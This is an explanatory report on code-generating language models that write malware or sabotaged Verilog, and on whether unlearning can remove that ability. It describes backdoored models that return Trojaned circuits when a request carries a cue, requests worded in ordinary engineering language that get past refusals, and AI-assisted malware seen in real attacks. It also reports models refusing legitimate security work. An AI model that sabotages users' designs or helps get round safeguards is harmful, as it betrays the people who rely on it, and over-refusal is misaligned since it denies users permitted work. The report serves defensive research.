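# Malicious hardware and malware from code-generating models, and whether the ability can be unlearned

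## Code models, malicious designs and what unlearning means

A code model is a language model trained to write programs or descriptions of hardware. A user types a request in plain English, and the model writes its answer one fragment of text, called a token, at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one. Chip designers already use such models for much of the work before manufacture. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) reviews systems that draft circuits, write tests for them and use compiler messages to correct mistakes. In one comparison it cites, covering 202 design tasks, circuits that models wrote in the hardware language Verilog passed simulation 83% to 88% of the time.

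Models that generate code can also produce harmful programs and sabotaged circuits. Some researchers propose removing this harmful ability after training, through a procedure called machine unlearning. How far this can work depends on where in training the harmful output originates.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns general patterns of language and code by predicting the next token across a vast body of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a particular job with a much smaller set of examples, such as English specifications paired with matching circuits. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), point out that different organisations often carry out these stages. One company may publish a pretrained model's parameters for anyone to run and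 retrain (open weights), a second may fine-tune the model on hardware designs, and a third may deploy it. They also cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training text, far more than any team could vet.

### From RTL text to silicon

Designers of most digital chips first describe the circuit in text at register-transfer level (RTL), usually in Verilog. *When Forgetting Builds Reliability* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that an RTL description specifies how data move between registers (small memory cells that update at each tick of the chip's clock) and what logic computes the next values. RTL looks much like a computer program, but it describes parts that all exist and operate at once.

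A synthesis tool translates the RTL into a netlist, which is a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Other software places the gates on the chip's surface and routes the wires. At tape-out, the last step of design, the team sends the finished layout to a factory, where it becomes the masks for printing the circuit onto silicon. Code models mostly work at the start of this process, writing the RTL. Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali (2026) stress in *RTLGuard* that malicious RTL that nobody catches carries through synthesis and fabrication into the physical product.

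Unlike a software company, a chip maker cannot fix a flaw in its product's wiring by sending customers an update. Mell and Bojanova (2024), in *Hardware Security Failure Scenarios*, another NIST publication, observe that many hardware bugs are part of the silicon itself, which makes them hard to fix or work around. They describe 98 ways a chip's security can fail, and most of the weaknesses on the public list they draw on have no counterpart in software. *LLM-Assisted Detection and Repair of Hardware Security Vulnerabilities in Verilog Designs* (2026) argues for early checking because bugs are easier to fix during design, and early repair avoids the later cost of replacing faulty hardware.

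The rule has exceptions. The security company Eclypsium notes that an update to firmware, the low-level software stored on a device, could correct some of the weaknesses in NIST's list. Some chips, called field-programmable gate arrays, let their owners load a new circuit after purchase. But if an ordinary chip has a flaw in its fixed logic, the owner can at best avoid using the faulty part or replace the chip.

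### Malware, hardware Trojans and dual use

Malware is software written to harm the people whose computers it runs on, for instance by spying on them or locking their files. A hardware Trojan is a hidden malicious change to a circuit design. Security researchers also use "Trojan" and "backdoor" for tampering with a machine-learning model, but a hardware Trojan is in the circuit, whether or not anyone has tampered with the model that wrote it.

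*SALAD* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a study of unlearning for hardware models, gives a harmless example. A user asks for an adder, a circuit that outputs the sum of two numbers, and the model returns a subtractor. In Verilog the two can differ by one character, a minus sign instead of a plus sign, and both are valid code.

A subtractor in place of an adder would fail the first test, but subtler sabotage is harder to spot. Rezakhani and colleagues warn that malicious designs often have correct syntax, look plausible and can pass both simulation and human review. Knechtel and colleagues describe an experiment in which a manipulated model substituted a slow type of adder for a fast one. The sums are still correct, so functional tests don't detect the substitution, but the customer gets a worse chip.

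Processors need subtractors, which are not malicious in themselves. The harm in the example comes from the mismatch between what the user requested and what the model delivered, and inspecting the subtractor alone would not reveal it. This is a small case of dual use, where the same knowledge or tool can serve harmless and harmful ends. A program that encrypts every file on a disk protects the owner who runs it, but an intruder can use the same program as ransomware. Hardware security teachers also rely on dual-use material, such as the open courseware Knechtel and colleagues mention, in which students practise inserting hardware Trojans.

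### Poisoned models and deliberate misuse

"Malicious code generation" covers two dangers with different victims. One is a poisoned model, which someone has fine-tuned on data containing malicious designs and which may give such designs to users who never asked for them. Rezakhani and colleagues describe how a careful company might end up with one. A design house wants to keep its circuits confidential, so it runs a compact model on its own machines instead of using cloud services. Because clean hardware data are scarce and training is expensive, it downloads a model that an outside party has already fine-tuned and whose training history it cannot verify. The model performs normally on standard tests but returns a compromised circuit on certain requests, which harms the design house.

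The other danger is deliberate misuse, where the user knowingly asks for malicious code or hardware, the model provides it, and someone else is harmed. Knechtel and colleagues describe a hardware-attack contest in which entrants with little hardware expertise used language-model agents to find vulnerabilities and insert severe Trojans, which didn't require tampering with the models' training data.

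NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, separates integrity violations from misuse enablement. In an integrity violation, an attacker makes a system work against its intended purpose, which can let the attacker exploit users' trust. In misuse enablement, an attacker gets around restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its outputs. Deliberate misuse is somewhat broader than misuse enablement, because a person who runs an unrestricted model at home has no restrictions to get around.

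Writing on hardware models often doesn't distinguish the two dangers. Wang and colleagues open with "the risk of malicious Verilog generation", which could mean either, although the threat they model is a poisoned fine-tuning set. NIST's glossary definition of unlearning is similarly ambiguous. It describes a technique that removes the influence of specific training data, and gives removing unwanted capabilities as one purpose. But if a model learned enough from its other training data to do the same thing, removing the specific data leaves the capability in place.

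The adder example shows that unlearning can fix a poisoned model without preventing deliberate misuse. Suppose unlearning works perfectly, and the poisoned model once again returns an adder whenever a user asks for one. A saboteur can still ask for a subtractor and put it where an adder belongs. The model will supply the subtractor, as it should, because thousands of legitimate designs need one.

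The example favours this argument because swapping a sign takes no special knowledge. Hiding a Trojan well takes more knowledge, and some of it may be rare enough in the training data that making a model forget it would hinder a novice. Successfully curing a poisoned model does not show how much of the ability to do harm depends on such rare material, which only experiments can settle.

### The aim of unlearning as a condition

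In words, the aim is that the model should behave as if it had never seen certain examples. The examples it is meant to lose make up the forget set, and those whose effect it is meant to keep make up the retain set. Liang and colleagues express the aim as a condition with two parts. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives the answer $y$ to the request $x$. Unlearning looks for new parameters $\theta^*$ such that

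$$\pi_{\theta^*}(y_f \mid x_f) \text{ is as low as possible for every pair } (x_f, y_f) \text{ in the forget set,}$$

$$\pi_{\theta^*}(y_v \mid x_v) \approx \pi_\theta(y_v \mid x_v) \text{ for every pair } (x_v, y_v) \text{ in a validation set.}$$

The validation set is a sample of the design work the model should still be able to do after unlearning. It serves as a proxy for all the abilities the model should keep, because nobody can check them all.

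In the running example, $x_f$ is the request for an adder and $y_f$ is the text of the subtractor. The first line requires that the model be very unlikely to answer $x_f$ with $y_f$. The second line requires that an honest request for a subtractor get the same answer as before, so the condition preserves the output that a saboteur would ask for. The second line is needed because a method that broke it to stop the saboteur would also stop an engineer who needs a subtractor.

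The first line also refers only to particular texts, so a model could satisfy it and still produce an equivalent design with different wire names. The condition does not guarantee that forgetting spreads from the listed examples to similar ones, so that must be measured.

Aiming for a probability "as low as possible" raises a further difficulty, because most of the text in a sabotaged circuit is ordinary Verilog. A model that had never seen the malicious examples would still assign some probability to much of it, so driving that probability towards zero would go beyond forgetting and could damage the model's ability to write normal code. Researchers therefore compare the unlearned model with a clean model, which is trained in the same way but without the malicious examples. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the clean model still reproduced about 74% of the malicious designs' text, by a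 measure of overlap, when it received the same requests. An unlearned model that scores near 74% has lost about what the malicious examples had added, while one that scores near zero has lost much more, though a chart of "forgetting" may make the lower score look better.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on a public hardware dataset together with 835 malicious designs. They made the "clean" model by fine-tuning another copy on the public data alone. They assume that the clean model is free of sensitive material, but nobody removed anything from the pretraining text. They ran two tests for earlier exposure on the clean model. One flagged between 91% and 100% of the items in three public hardware collections, and the other flagged between 39% and 70%. Such tests are indirect, and the items were ordinary designs and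 benchmark problems, not Trojans. Still, the results are a reason to treat the clean model as free of those 835 designs and nothing more. If an unlearned model matches the clean model, unlearning has undone the poisoning, but the model could still be harmful.

### Why developers rarely retrain

The surest way to make a model behave as if it had never seen some data is to delete the data and train the model again. Vassilev and colleagues call this exact unlearning, and distinguish it from approximate methods, which adjust the existing parameters to remove the data's influence. Exact unlearning takes more computation.

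Retraining a model from scratch can take an enormous amount of computing time. Liang and colleagues put the training of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, at about 1.46 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors, or about two months on a thousand of them running continuously. A developer who later found more bad data would have to start over. Wang and colleagues say that selecting data carefully beforehand does not solve the problem either, because they consider it virtually impossible to clean a large training set completely.

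That figure applies when the unwanted examples are in the pretraining data. If they entered only during fine-tuning, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, a developer can return to the pretrained model and repeat the fine-tuning without them, which takes far less computation. This counts as exact unlearning under NIST's definition, which includes retraining from a saved checkpoint. Anyone who can list the malicious examples well enough to build a forget set can usually delete them from the fine-tuning data as well. For a developer who still has the pretrained model and the data, the alternative to approximate unlearning is therefore to repeat the fine-tuning, not to spend 1.46 million hours on pretraining.

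The design house with a downloaded model is worse off. It cannot repeat the fine-tuning without the original training data, and it has no list of poisoned examples to use as a forget set. More training on good data may not help. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training. Rezakhani and colleagues, who propose a rival method, count the need for a forget set among the main weaknesses of unlearning. Their method uses a small trusted model to steer the suspect one and needs only a limited number of clean designs.

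## Why a model that writes code can write malicious code and hardware

A code model can learn to produce malicious output in two ways. Ordinary training can teach it the operations that malware needs, because harmless software uses them too. Its training data can also contain malicious examples, which it learns to reproduce. To unlearn the malicious examples, a developer can list them in a forget set, but could hardly make the model forget every program that opens a file without ruining it.

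### Harmless operations and harmful purposes

A backup program searches a computer's disk for documents, copies them, encrypts the copies and sends them over the internet to a remote server. A program that steals documents can do the same things in the same order. The difference is that the computer's owner agreed to the backup and chose the server, and neither fact appears in the code.

A model learns these operations from backup tools, web browsers, password managers and many other legitimate programs. It would still learn them even if a developer removed all malware from the training text. Effective malware often needs more, such as ways to avoid detection, and only experiments can show how much of that a model can produce from general skill.

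Public code includes malware. To build *RMCBench*, a test of whether models refuse to write malicious code, Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for repositories about malware that at least 200 users had starred. They found 392, though some proved irrelevant. A model trained on GitHub has probably trained on similar material, even if nobody meant to poison its training data.

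Developers try to prevent misuse by further training models to refuse harmful requests, but this need not remove the underlying skill. Chen and colleagues gave 11 models requests for malicious programs. The models refused 60.80% of the requests that contained openly malicious words, such as "virus", but only 28.43% of those that merely described what the program should do. We would expect this gap if harmful functions look like ordinary programming when they aren't labelled as harmful. However, the 80 labelled requests and the 102 unlabelled ones did not ask for the same programs, and some of the unlabelled programs may have had more plausible legitimate uses, which could account for some of the gap.

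### Malicious examples in the training data

Malicious examples can also change what a model does for users who mean no harm. Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this for Verilog in *RTL-Breaker*. They assumed an attacker who doesn't control the training but can influence the training data, for example by owning a public repository that a developer later copies. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B on public Verilog mixed with malicious examples, which made up 4% to 5% of the set. For a memory circuit, that meant four or five malicious designs alongside 95 clean ones.

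The resulting model wrote normal circuits for most requests but returned a sabotaged design when a request contained a particular cue. Five case studies covered memories, arithmetic circuits and components that schedule access to a shared resource. One produced the slow adder that Knechtel and colleagues cite. In others, the sabotaged circuit mishandled data under rare conditions.

Mankali and colleagues then ran the poisoned models on VerilogEval, a standard set of Verilog design problems with automatic tests. Each model made ten attempts per problem, and its score was the average share of attempts that passed (Pass@1). In two of the case studies, the poisoned model scored 97% and 95% as high as the clean model. A company that checked a downloaded model this way would see only a slightly lower score, because the benchmark's requests don't contain the cue.

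The malicious examples contributed something fairly narrow, a tendency to produce sabotaged designs in response to certain requests. Llama 3 already had general programming skill before the experiment, and the clean training examples taught it more Verilog. The sabotaged designs were also valid Verilog and shared most of their text with clean ones.

The experiment used fine-tuning, so it does not show how many malicious examples an attacker would need to get into a pretraining set. The researchers wrote the malicious examples themselves and did not put the results through a full chip-design process. They acknowledge that design teams normally test a circuit and compare it with a reference model of its behaviour, which would catch some sabotage. To get past these checks, an attacker would need an alteration that ordinary tests are unlikely to exercise, or one like the slow adder.

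Filtering the data before training can make the model worse at writing code. When Mankali and colleagues removed all comments from the training code as a crude precaution, the model's Pass@1 score fell by a factor of 1.62. Comments explain in English what the code does, so removing them also removes information that helps the model learn.

### How often models refuse

The best-known early figure comes from Chen and colleagues, who found that 11 models refused an average of 28.71% of 473 requests. This average covers several different tasks, so it is not the rate at which models refuse a simple request for malware, though people sometimes read it that way. In 191 of the requests, the researchers supplied existing malicious code and asked the model to complete it or translate it into another programming language. The models refused only 11.52% of these. Another 100 requests included text that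 earlier users had devised to get around refusals.

The remaining 182 are plain requests in words, and the models refused about 43% of them on average, weighting the published rates by the number of requests in each group. The low refusal rate for existing code is still worrying, but someone who asks for a translation already has the malware, so the model adds less than it would by writing the program from scratch. The models also date from 2024 or earlier and include GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

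*LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on 320 handwritten requests for malicious programs. On average, the models refused 60.93% of plain requests. Models specialised for code refused 70.56%, and general-purpose models 51.19%. The difference from the 43% found a year earlier doesn't show that refusal rates rose, because the two studies used different requests, models and scoring.

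Answers are also hard to score. With thousands to grade, researchers usually have another language model decide whether each one is a refusal. Li and colleagues checked three such judges against human experts on 300 answers. The best, GPT-4o, matched the experts exactly on both refusal and answer quality only 68% of the time.

A model that does not refuse a request may still give a useless answer. Li and colleagues graded answers from 1, for incoherent or irrelevant text, to 4, for well-developed code that accurately fulfils the request. Even a 4 is based on a judge reading the code, which is weaker evidence than running it. So a refusal rate of 61% does not mean that the other 39% of requests produced working malware.

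Anthropic compared a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 5, with its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, on cyber-related test cases in its programming tool, Claude Code. Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably, but it also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but the trade-off makes sense because harmless and harmful programs share so many operations. A model that refuses more requests involving a given operation will also refuse some legitimate ones.

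### Requests for code and requests for knowledge

Much of the confusion over refusal rates comes from mixing requests for working software ("Write a program that records every keystroke") with requests for security knowledge ("Explain how such programs work"), which a person would still have to put into practice. Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, argue that testers should report the two separately, because a single rate cannot distinguish a model that refuses to write malware but explains it from one that writes malware but refuses to explain it.

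The distortion is easy to calculate. If a fraction $w$ of a test's requests ask for code, the overall refusal rate is

$$R = w\,R_{\text{code}} + (1-w)\,R_{\text{knowledge}}.$$

Suppose a model refuses 30% of code requests and 90% of knowledge requests. It would refuse 42% of all requests on a test with 80% code requests and 78% on a test with 20%, so the same model would look almost twice as safe on the second test.

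The gap in real models can be as large as in this invented case. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) cite their unpublished tests of 13 coding models. Every model refused knowledge requests more often than code requests, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. For the model with the largest gap, changing a test from half code requests to all code requests would lower the overall refusal rate by about 36 points.

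The direction of the gap is surprising, since one might expect a model to be more careful with working malware than with an explanation of it. The tests may partly explain this. All 388 knowledge requests in the first collection come from AdvBench, which researchers have reused widely since 2023. Developers may have trained their models to refuse those requests or close variants of them, which would raise the refusal rate for knowledge requests without making the models more cautious about such requests in general. Until the tests are published, the size of the gap should be treated as provisional.

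The sorting seems reliable. Young and Moody took 3,133 requests from four public benchmarks and had five language models label each one as code or knowledge by majority vote. After further checks, they kept 1,554 code requests and 388 knowledge requests. They then expanded the pool to eight benchmarks and replaced four of the five judges, one of them only with a newer version of the same model. *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) describes this larger collection, which has 4,748 code requests and 1,923 knowledge requests.

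The two panels reached the same majority verdict on 94.45% of the requests they both labelled. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two sets of labels match perfectly, was 0.952 on the 3,031 requests that both panels had assigned to one of the two categories. Two panels with mostly different judges can therefore sort requests in nearly the same way, but these figures don't measure how any coding model responds to requests in either category.

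The paper also gives a practical reason for the separation. Defenders need to discuss weaknesses and attack techniques openly, so a model that refuses every question about malware would hamper teaching and security research. The paper argues that a program that works as soon as someone runs it deserves more caution, so coding models should meet a higher standard of refusal than general chatbots. But the boundary is less firm in use than in a test, because a user who gets a detailed explanation can ask a model to turn it into code one harmless-looking piece at a time. Separate refusal rates for single requests would not measure that.

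### What is different about hardware

In their review of 13 general collections of malicious requests, Young and Moody list hardware attacks, firmware and supply chains among the subjects with too little coverage. Most of the evidence on hardware therefore comes from specialised studies.

Knechtel and colleagues review a contest in which novices inserted Trojans with the help of language models. The contest is direct evidence that models can assist deliberate misuse, but measuring how much they helped would require a comparison group working without them.

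Knechtel and colleagues also report that models refuse legitimate hardware security work but comply with harmful requests worded in ordinary engineering language. This finding comes from *HarmChip* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2026), which found that compliance with such disguised requests ranged from under 10% to 100% across 16 recent models. The review by Knechtel and colleagues says even the models with the strongest safety training have almost no resistance. That does not fit the results in *HarmChip*, where the four most resistant models each complied less than 10% of the time on the harder of two sets of requests.

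The percentages also depend on the test's design. The researchers chose requests partly by whether six of the models complied with them, and a language model judged the answers. The results are good evidence that models differ greatly, but they don't measure how often a model would help a saboteur in ordinary use.

Differences this large suggest that refusals depend heavily on each developer's safety training. The differences don't show which models could write a Trojan, because a model may comply but produce a poor design, or refuse despite being capable of a better one.

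### AI-written malware in real use

Outside laboratories and contests, the public evidence is mostly about software. It comes largely from companies that sell security products or AI models, and it depends on their ability to recognise code written by a model. Lindsay Kaye of the security company HUMAN Security explained why this is difficult in an interview for Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (2026). Scripts from a model often have a tidy comment on every function, uniform log messages and sometimes emojis. But many malicious programs reach analysts after they have been compiled into instructions for the processor, which removes the comments.

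Kaye said that in her current job she had not, to her knowledge, analysed any malware written entirely by AI. She named VoidLink, which the security company Check Point had disclosed, as an example of such malware. Careful authors can remove the obvious signs of a model's work, and some human programmers also write tidy comments, so any count of AI-written malware could be too low or too high.

In several documented cases, a model contributed one part of an otherwise familiar attack. The security firm Huntress investigated a June 2026 intrusion in which the attacker ran a script, apparently written by AI, that listed the users and computers on a company's network. According to SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026), the attacker had got in with stolen credentials and used legitimate cloud tools to take data out. Administrators need the same kind of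 inventory of their own networks, so the script performed an ordinary task for a malicious purpose. However, antivirus software that looks for known malicious files would not recognise a script made for a single attack.

Google's threat-intelligence team reported in November 2025 that attackers had moved beyond using models to save time and were experimenting with malware that generates scripts and changes its own code while it runs (Google, 2025). Larsen, a member of the team, says in his summary *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* that the hacking group APT28 had used one such program, PROMPTSTEAL, in live operations. He describes another, PROMPTFLUX, as experimental.

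In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) presented evidence that attackers had become more productive at several tasks in late 2025, including malware development. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cyber-response team, relayed the findings in *Google Reports Hackers Using Gemini to Develop Malware and Conduct End-to-End Cyberattacks* (2026), which mentions state-backed groups using Google's model Gemini to write, refine and debug code. The notice is a useful warning but does not independently confirm Google's findings.

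The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers, like ordinary users, most often used models for research and troubleshooting. In CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two malware families used against Ukrainian organisations, the analysts attributed large blocks of inactive code to a model. The blocks seemed to be there to make the rest of the code look innocent. The model's identifiable contribution to both families was therefore harmless code, which a filter for malicious output would have no clear reason to block.

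Another program, an Android backdoor called PROMPTSPY, sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen as it runs and receives instructions on where to tap or swipe. A legitimate assistant for someone who cannot use a touchscreen might do much the same. The model contributes more here than in the network script because it selects actions during the attack, but the malware's developers still had to build the program that carries them out.

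The most serious case in the May edition is a zero-day exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software weakness before the maker has had a chance to fix it. Criminals planned to use it on a large scale, and Google says finding it early may have prevented this. The exploit got past the second step of a login, though the attacker still needed a valid username and password. Google's analysts have "high confidence" that a model helped find the weakness and write the exploit. Their evidence is the code's textbook style, its many explanatory notes and a severity score that the model apparently invented. These signs make a model's involvement likely, but they don't show how much direction it needed from a skilled person.

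Attackers can also give a model specialised knowledge when they use it, so that knowledge does not have to come from its training data. Google's analysts saw some attackers experiment with a collection of more than 85,000 past vulnerability cases, which helps a model examine code more like an expert.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 malware samples with links to AI. Only 12, about 3%, had reached computers in real use, according to *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026). Unit 42's own account, *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026), presents existing tools that monitor a program's behaviour as effective against AI-written code, but Palo Alto Networks sells such tools. The 3% figure has little meaning without the equivalent share for human-written malware, though it does suggest that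 most of the samples were experiments or failures.

A low success rate may matter less if attackers can make many more attempts. Kaye's team, which works mainly on advertising fraud, used to find tens of fake apps in a campaign and now finds hundreds. *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, a Hindustan Times article on a later Google report, quotes John Hultquist, the threat-intelligence group's chief analyst, as saying that attackers mostly still go after known weaknesses, "just with much greater speed and scale". AI agents can now compare a program before and after a security update, work out what the update fixed, and write and test an attack on computers that haven't installed it. Defenders make the same comparison to check that a fix works.

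## How unlearning is carried out and measured

Approximate unlearning is a short round of extra training. A developer chooses a forget set, a retain set and a loss (a number that training reduces), trains for a few passes over the data, called epochs, and tests the result. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the forget set was the 835 malicious designs, and the retain set was the public hardware data on which the poisoned model had also trained. They tried six methods and examined each model after one, two and three epochs.

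The methods differ mainly in their loss function, and this choice strongly affects how much harmless ability the model loses when it unlearns the malicious examples.

### The combined objective

Most of the methods start from the loss that ordinary training reduces. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$ that is $|y|$ tokens long, the average loss per token is

$$L = -\frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

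The loss is low for text that the model is likely to produce. If the model gives every token of the answer a probability of about 90%, the loss is 0.1. If it gives every token about 5%, the loss is 3. Wang and colleagues write the aim of unlearning as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta),$$

where the two terms are the average losses over the retain set and the forget set. Because of the minus sign, training lowers the loss on harmless designs and raises it on malicious ones. The positive number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the forgetting gets. At each step, the software calculates the gradient, which is the change in the parameters that would raise the whole expression fastest, and moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction.

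### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

Gradient ascent, the simplest method, ignores the retain set and only raises the loss on the forget set. This is the same as minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right],$$

the average log-probability of the answers in the forget set $D_f$. The expression has no lower limit. Halving an answer's probability always lowers its logarithm by the same amount, so the hundredth halving counts for as much as the first.

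Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on the malicious examples, with the aim of undoing the training that lowered it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that gradient ascent takes a new path rather than retracing that of the original training, and so leaves the model's internal representations of the material largely intact.

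*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, whom a model can know about only from the benchmark's training data. The model's general usefulness soon fell to zero. Its forgetting improved briefly, then got worse as the model began to write gibberish. Gibberish counts as worse forgetting because a model that had never seen the authors would still write fluently and would only get the facts wrong. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, the best result came after six training steps. A developer could stop early, but the researchers found no pattern that would predict when to stop.

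Gradient difference uses the full combined objective, including the retain loss. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared it with gradient ascent for forgetting 5% of the TOFU authors. The original model scored 0.62 for general usefulness. Gradient ascent reduced this to 0.00, and gradient difference only to 0.56. But on questions about the forgotten authors, neither model behaved like one retrained without them. The retain examples preserved much of the model's harmless ability but did little to make the forgetting more accurate.

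### Preference optimisation and NPO

Preference optimisation trains the model to give a different answer to the same request, such as "I don't know" to a question about a person. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a version with this refusal as the preferred answer and the original text as the rejected one. Zhang and colleagues observed that models trained this way also tended to answer "I don't know" to commonsense questions. For a request for a sabotaged circuit, a correct circuit would be a more useful answer than a refusal, but somebody would have to supply one for every item in the forget set.

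Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, needs only the rejected answer. It lowers that answer's probability relative to a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning. NPO pushes the model in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies the push on each example by

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta}}.$$

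The two models are identical at the start, so $W$ is 1. As the answer becomes much less likely than it was originally, $W$ falls towards 0 and the push weakens. The setting $\beta$ controls how quickly this happens, and as $\beta$ approaches 0, NPO becomes gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the original model grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

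On TOFU, raising the weight of NPO's retain loss from 0 to 2 improved the model's general usefulness and, unexpectedly, its forgetting, although a weight of 5 made forgetting worse again. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain examples preserve the model's usual sentence patterns, so it answers fluently and gets only the facts wrong.

Fan and colleagues found a weakness in the comparison with a reference model. They trained a model on only one half of a forget set, so only that half needed unlearning, and then tried to unlearn both halves. They scored the result with a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. A value near 1 means almost no detectable difference, and a value below 0.05 means the two clearly differ. NPO scored 0.47 on the half the model had never trained on and 0.00 on the half it had memorised.

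NPO's results on malicious hardware should be read with particular caution. Wang and colleagues state that they used the original Llama 3.1 8B, not the poisoned model, as the reference for methods that need one. The poisoned model is initially more likely than the original to produce the malicious designs, so $W$ starts above 1 and falls to 1 only when the two models are equally likely to produce them. This version of NPO therefore pushes the model away from those designs more strongly, and for longer, than the one Zhang and colleagues designed.

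### SimNPO and a worked example

Fan and colleagues proposed SimNPO, which drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token. If $L$ is again the average loss per token, its forget loss on one example is

$$\ell_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(\beta L-\gamma), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A higher $\gamma$ makes the forgetting stricter. Fan and colleagues normally set it to 0, because the model loses more of its general ability at higher values. In their test with the half-memorised forget set, SimNPO scored 0.70 on both halves.

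With $\gamma = 0$, the size of the push on an example depends only on $\beta$ and on the average loss per token, $L$:

$$\text{push} = 2\,\sigma(-\beta L).$$

Gradient ascent on the same average loss always pushes with size 1. Taking $\beta = 2.5$ as an illustration gives these values:

| Average loss per token | Typical probability of each token | SimNPO's push | Gradient ascent's push |
|---|---|---|---|
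| 0.1 | 90% | 0.88 | 1 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.15 | 1 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.001 | 1 |

Suppose a poisoned model has almost memorised a malicious design, so that $L$ is 0.1. At first, gradient ascent and SimNPO both push hard to make the design less likely. By the time $L$ reaches 3, the model is very unlikely to reproduce the design, and SimNPO has almost stopped pushing, but gradient ascent still pushes as hard as it did at the start. Most of the design's text is ordinary Verilog, so the extra pushing makes the model less likely to write words and symbols that harmless circuits also need. This happens for hundreds of designs in every epoch, and with no retain set to counteract it, the model can end up unable to write Verilog at all.

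The relative sizes of the gradients matter more than their absolute sizes because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, AdamW, the algorithm they used to turn gradients into parameter changes, cancels out any overall change of scale. Once the model has forgotten one design, SimNPO draws almost all of each update from the retain examples and the designs the model still remembers, while under gradient ascent the forgotten design still contributes its full share.

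Even a fading push doesn't stop at the right point by itself. Wang and colleagues report that the poisoned model gives the malicious designs an average probability of 79% per token, compared with 48% for the clean model. With $\beta = 2.5$, these averages correspond to pushes of roughly 0.71 and 0.28, so a model that had already reached the clean model's level would still receive more than a third of the initial push. Wang and colleagues could choose when to stop by comparing each unlearned model with their clean one, but a developer without a clean model couldn't make that comparison.

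Researchers also disagree about how well SimNPO protects a model's other abilities. Fan and colleagues found that it protects them better than NPO does. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that models trained with SimNPO often drift far from the original and lose much of their usefulness, even with a retain loss, because nothing in SimNPO's own loss limits the drift. Papers also use the name for different procedures. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes SimNPO as having no explicit retain objective, while the full method of Fan and colleagues includes one.

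*GROM* (2026) presents a method newer than SimNPO that edits the parameters in a single step, without repeated training. It scored 55.93 overall, against 49.81 for SimNPO, on the news articles in *MUSE* (2024), another unlearning benchmark.

### RMU

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's internal calculations instead of directly lowering the probability of an answer. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, developed it to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. RMU pushes the activations for text in the forget set towards a meaningless target:

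$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb{E}_{x_f}\!\left[\frac{1}{|x_f|}\sum_{t\in x_f}\big\|M_{\text{updated}}(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\big\|^2\right].$$

Here $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ stands for the activations of token $t$ at one chosen layer. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction that stays the same throughout, and $c$ sets how far along it the target lies. A retain loss keeps the activations for harmless text close to those of a frozen copy of the original model:

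$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}=\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\!\left[\frac{1}{|x_r|}\sum_{t\in x_r}\big\|M_{\text{updated}}(t)-M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\big\|^2\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

RMU changes a model so that, when it processes hazardous text, its later layers receive activations they cannot use. Unlike gradient ascent, RMU has a natural end point because the forget loss reaches zero when the activations match their target. Li and colleagues changed only three layers. They acknowledge that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it.

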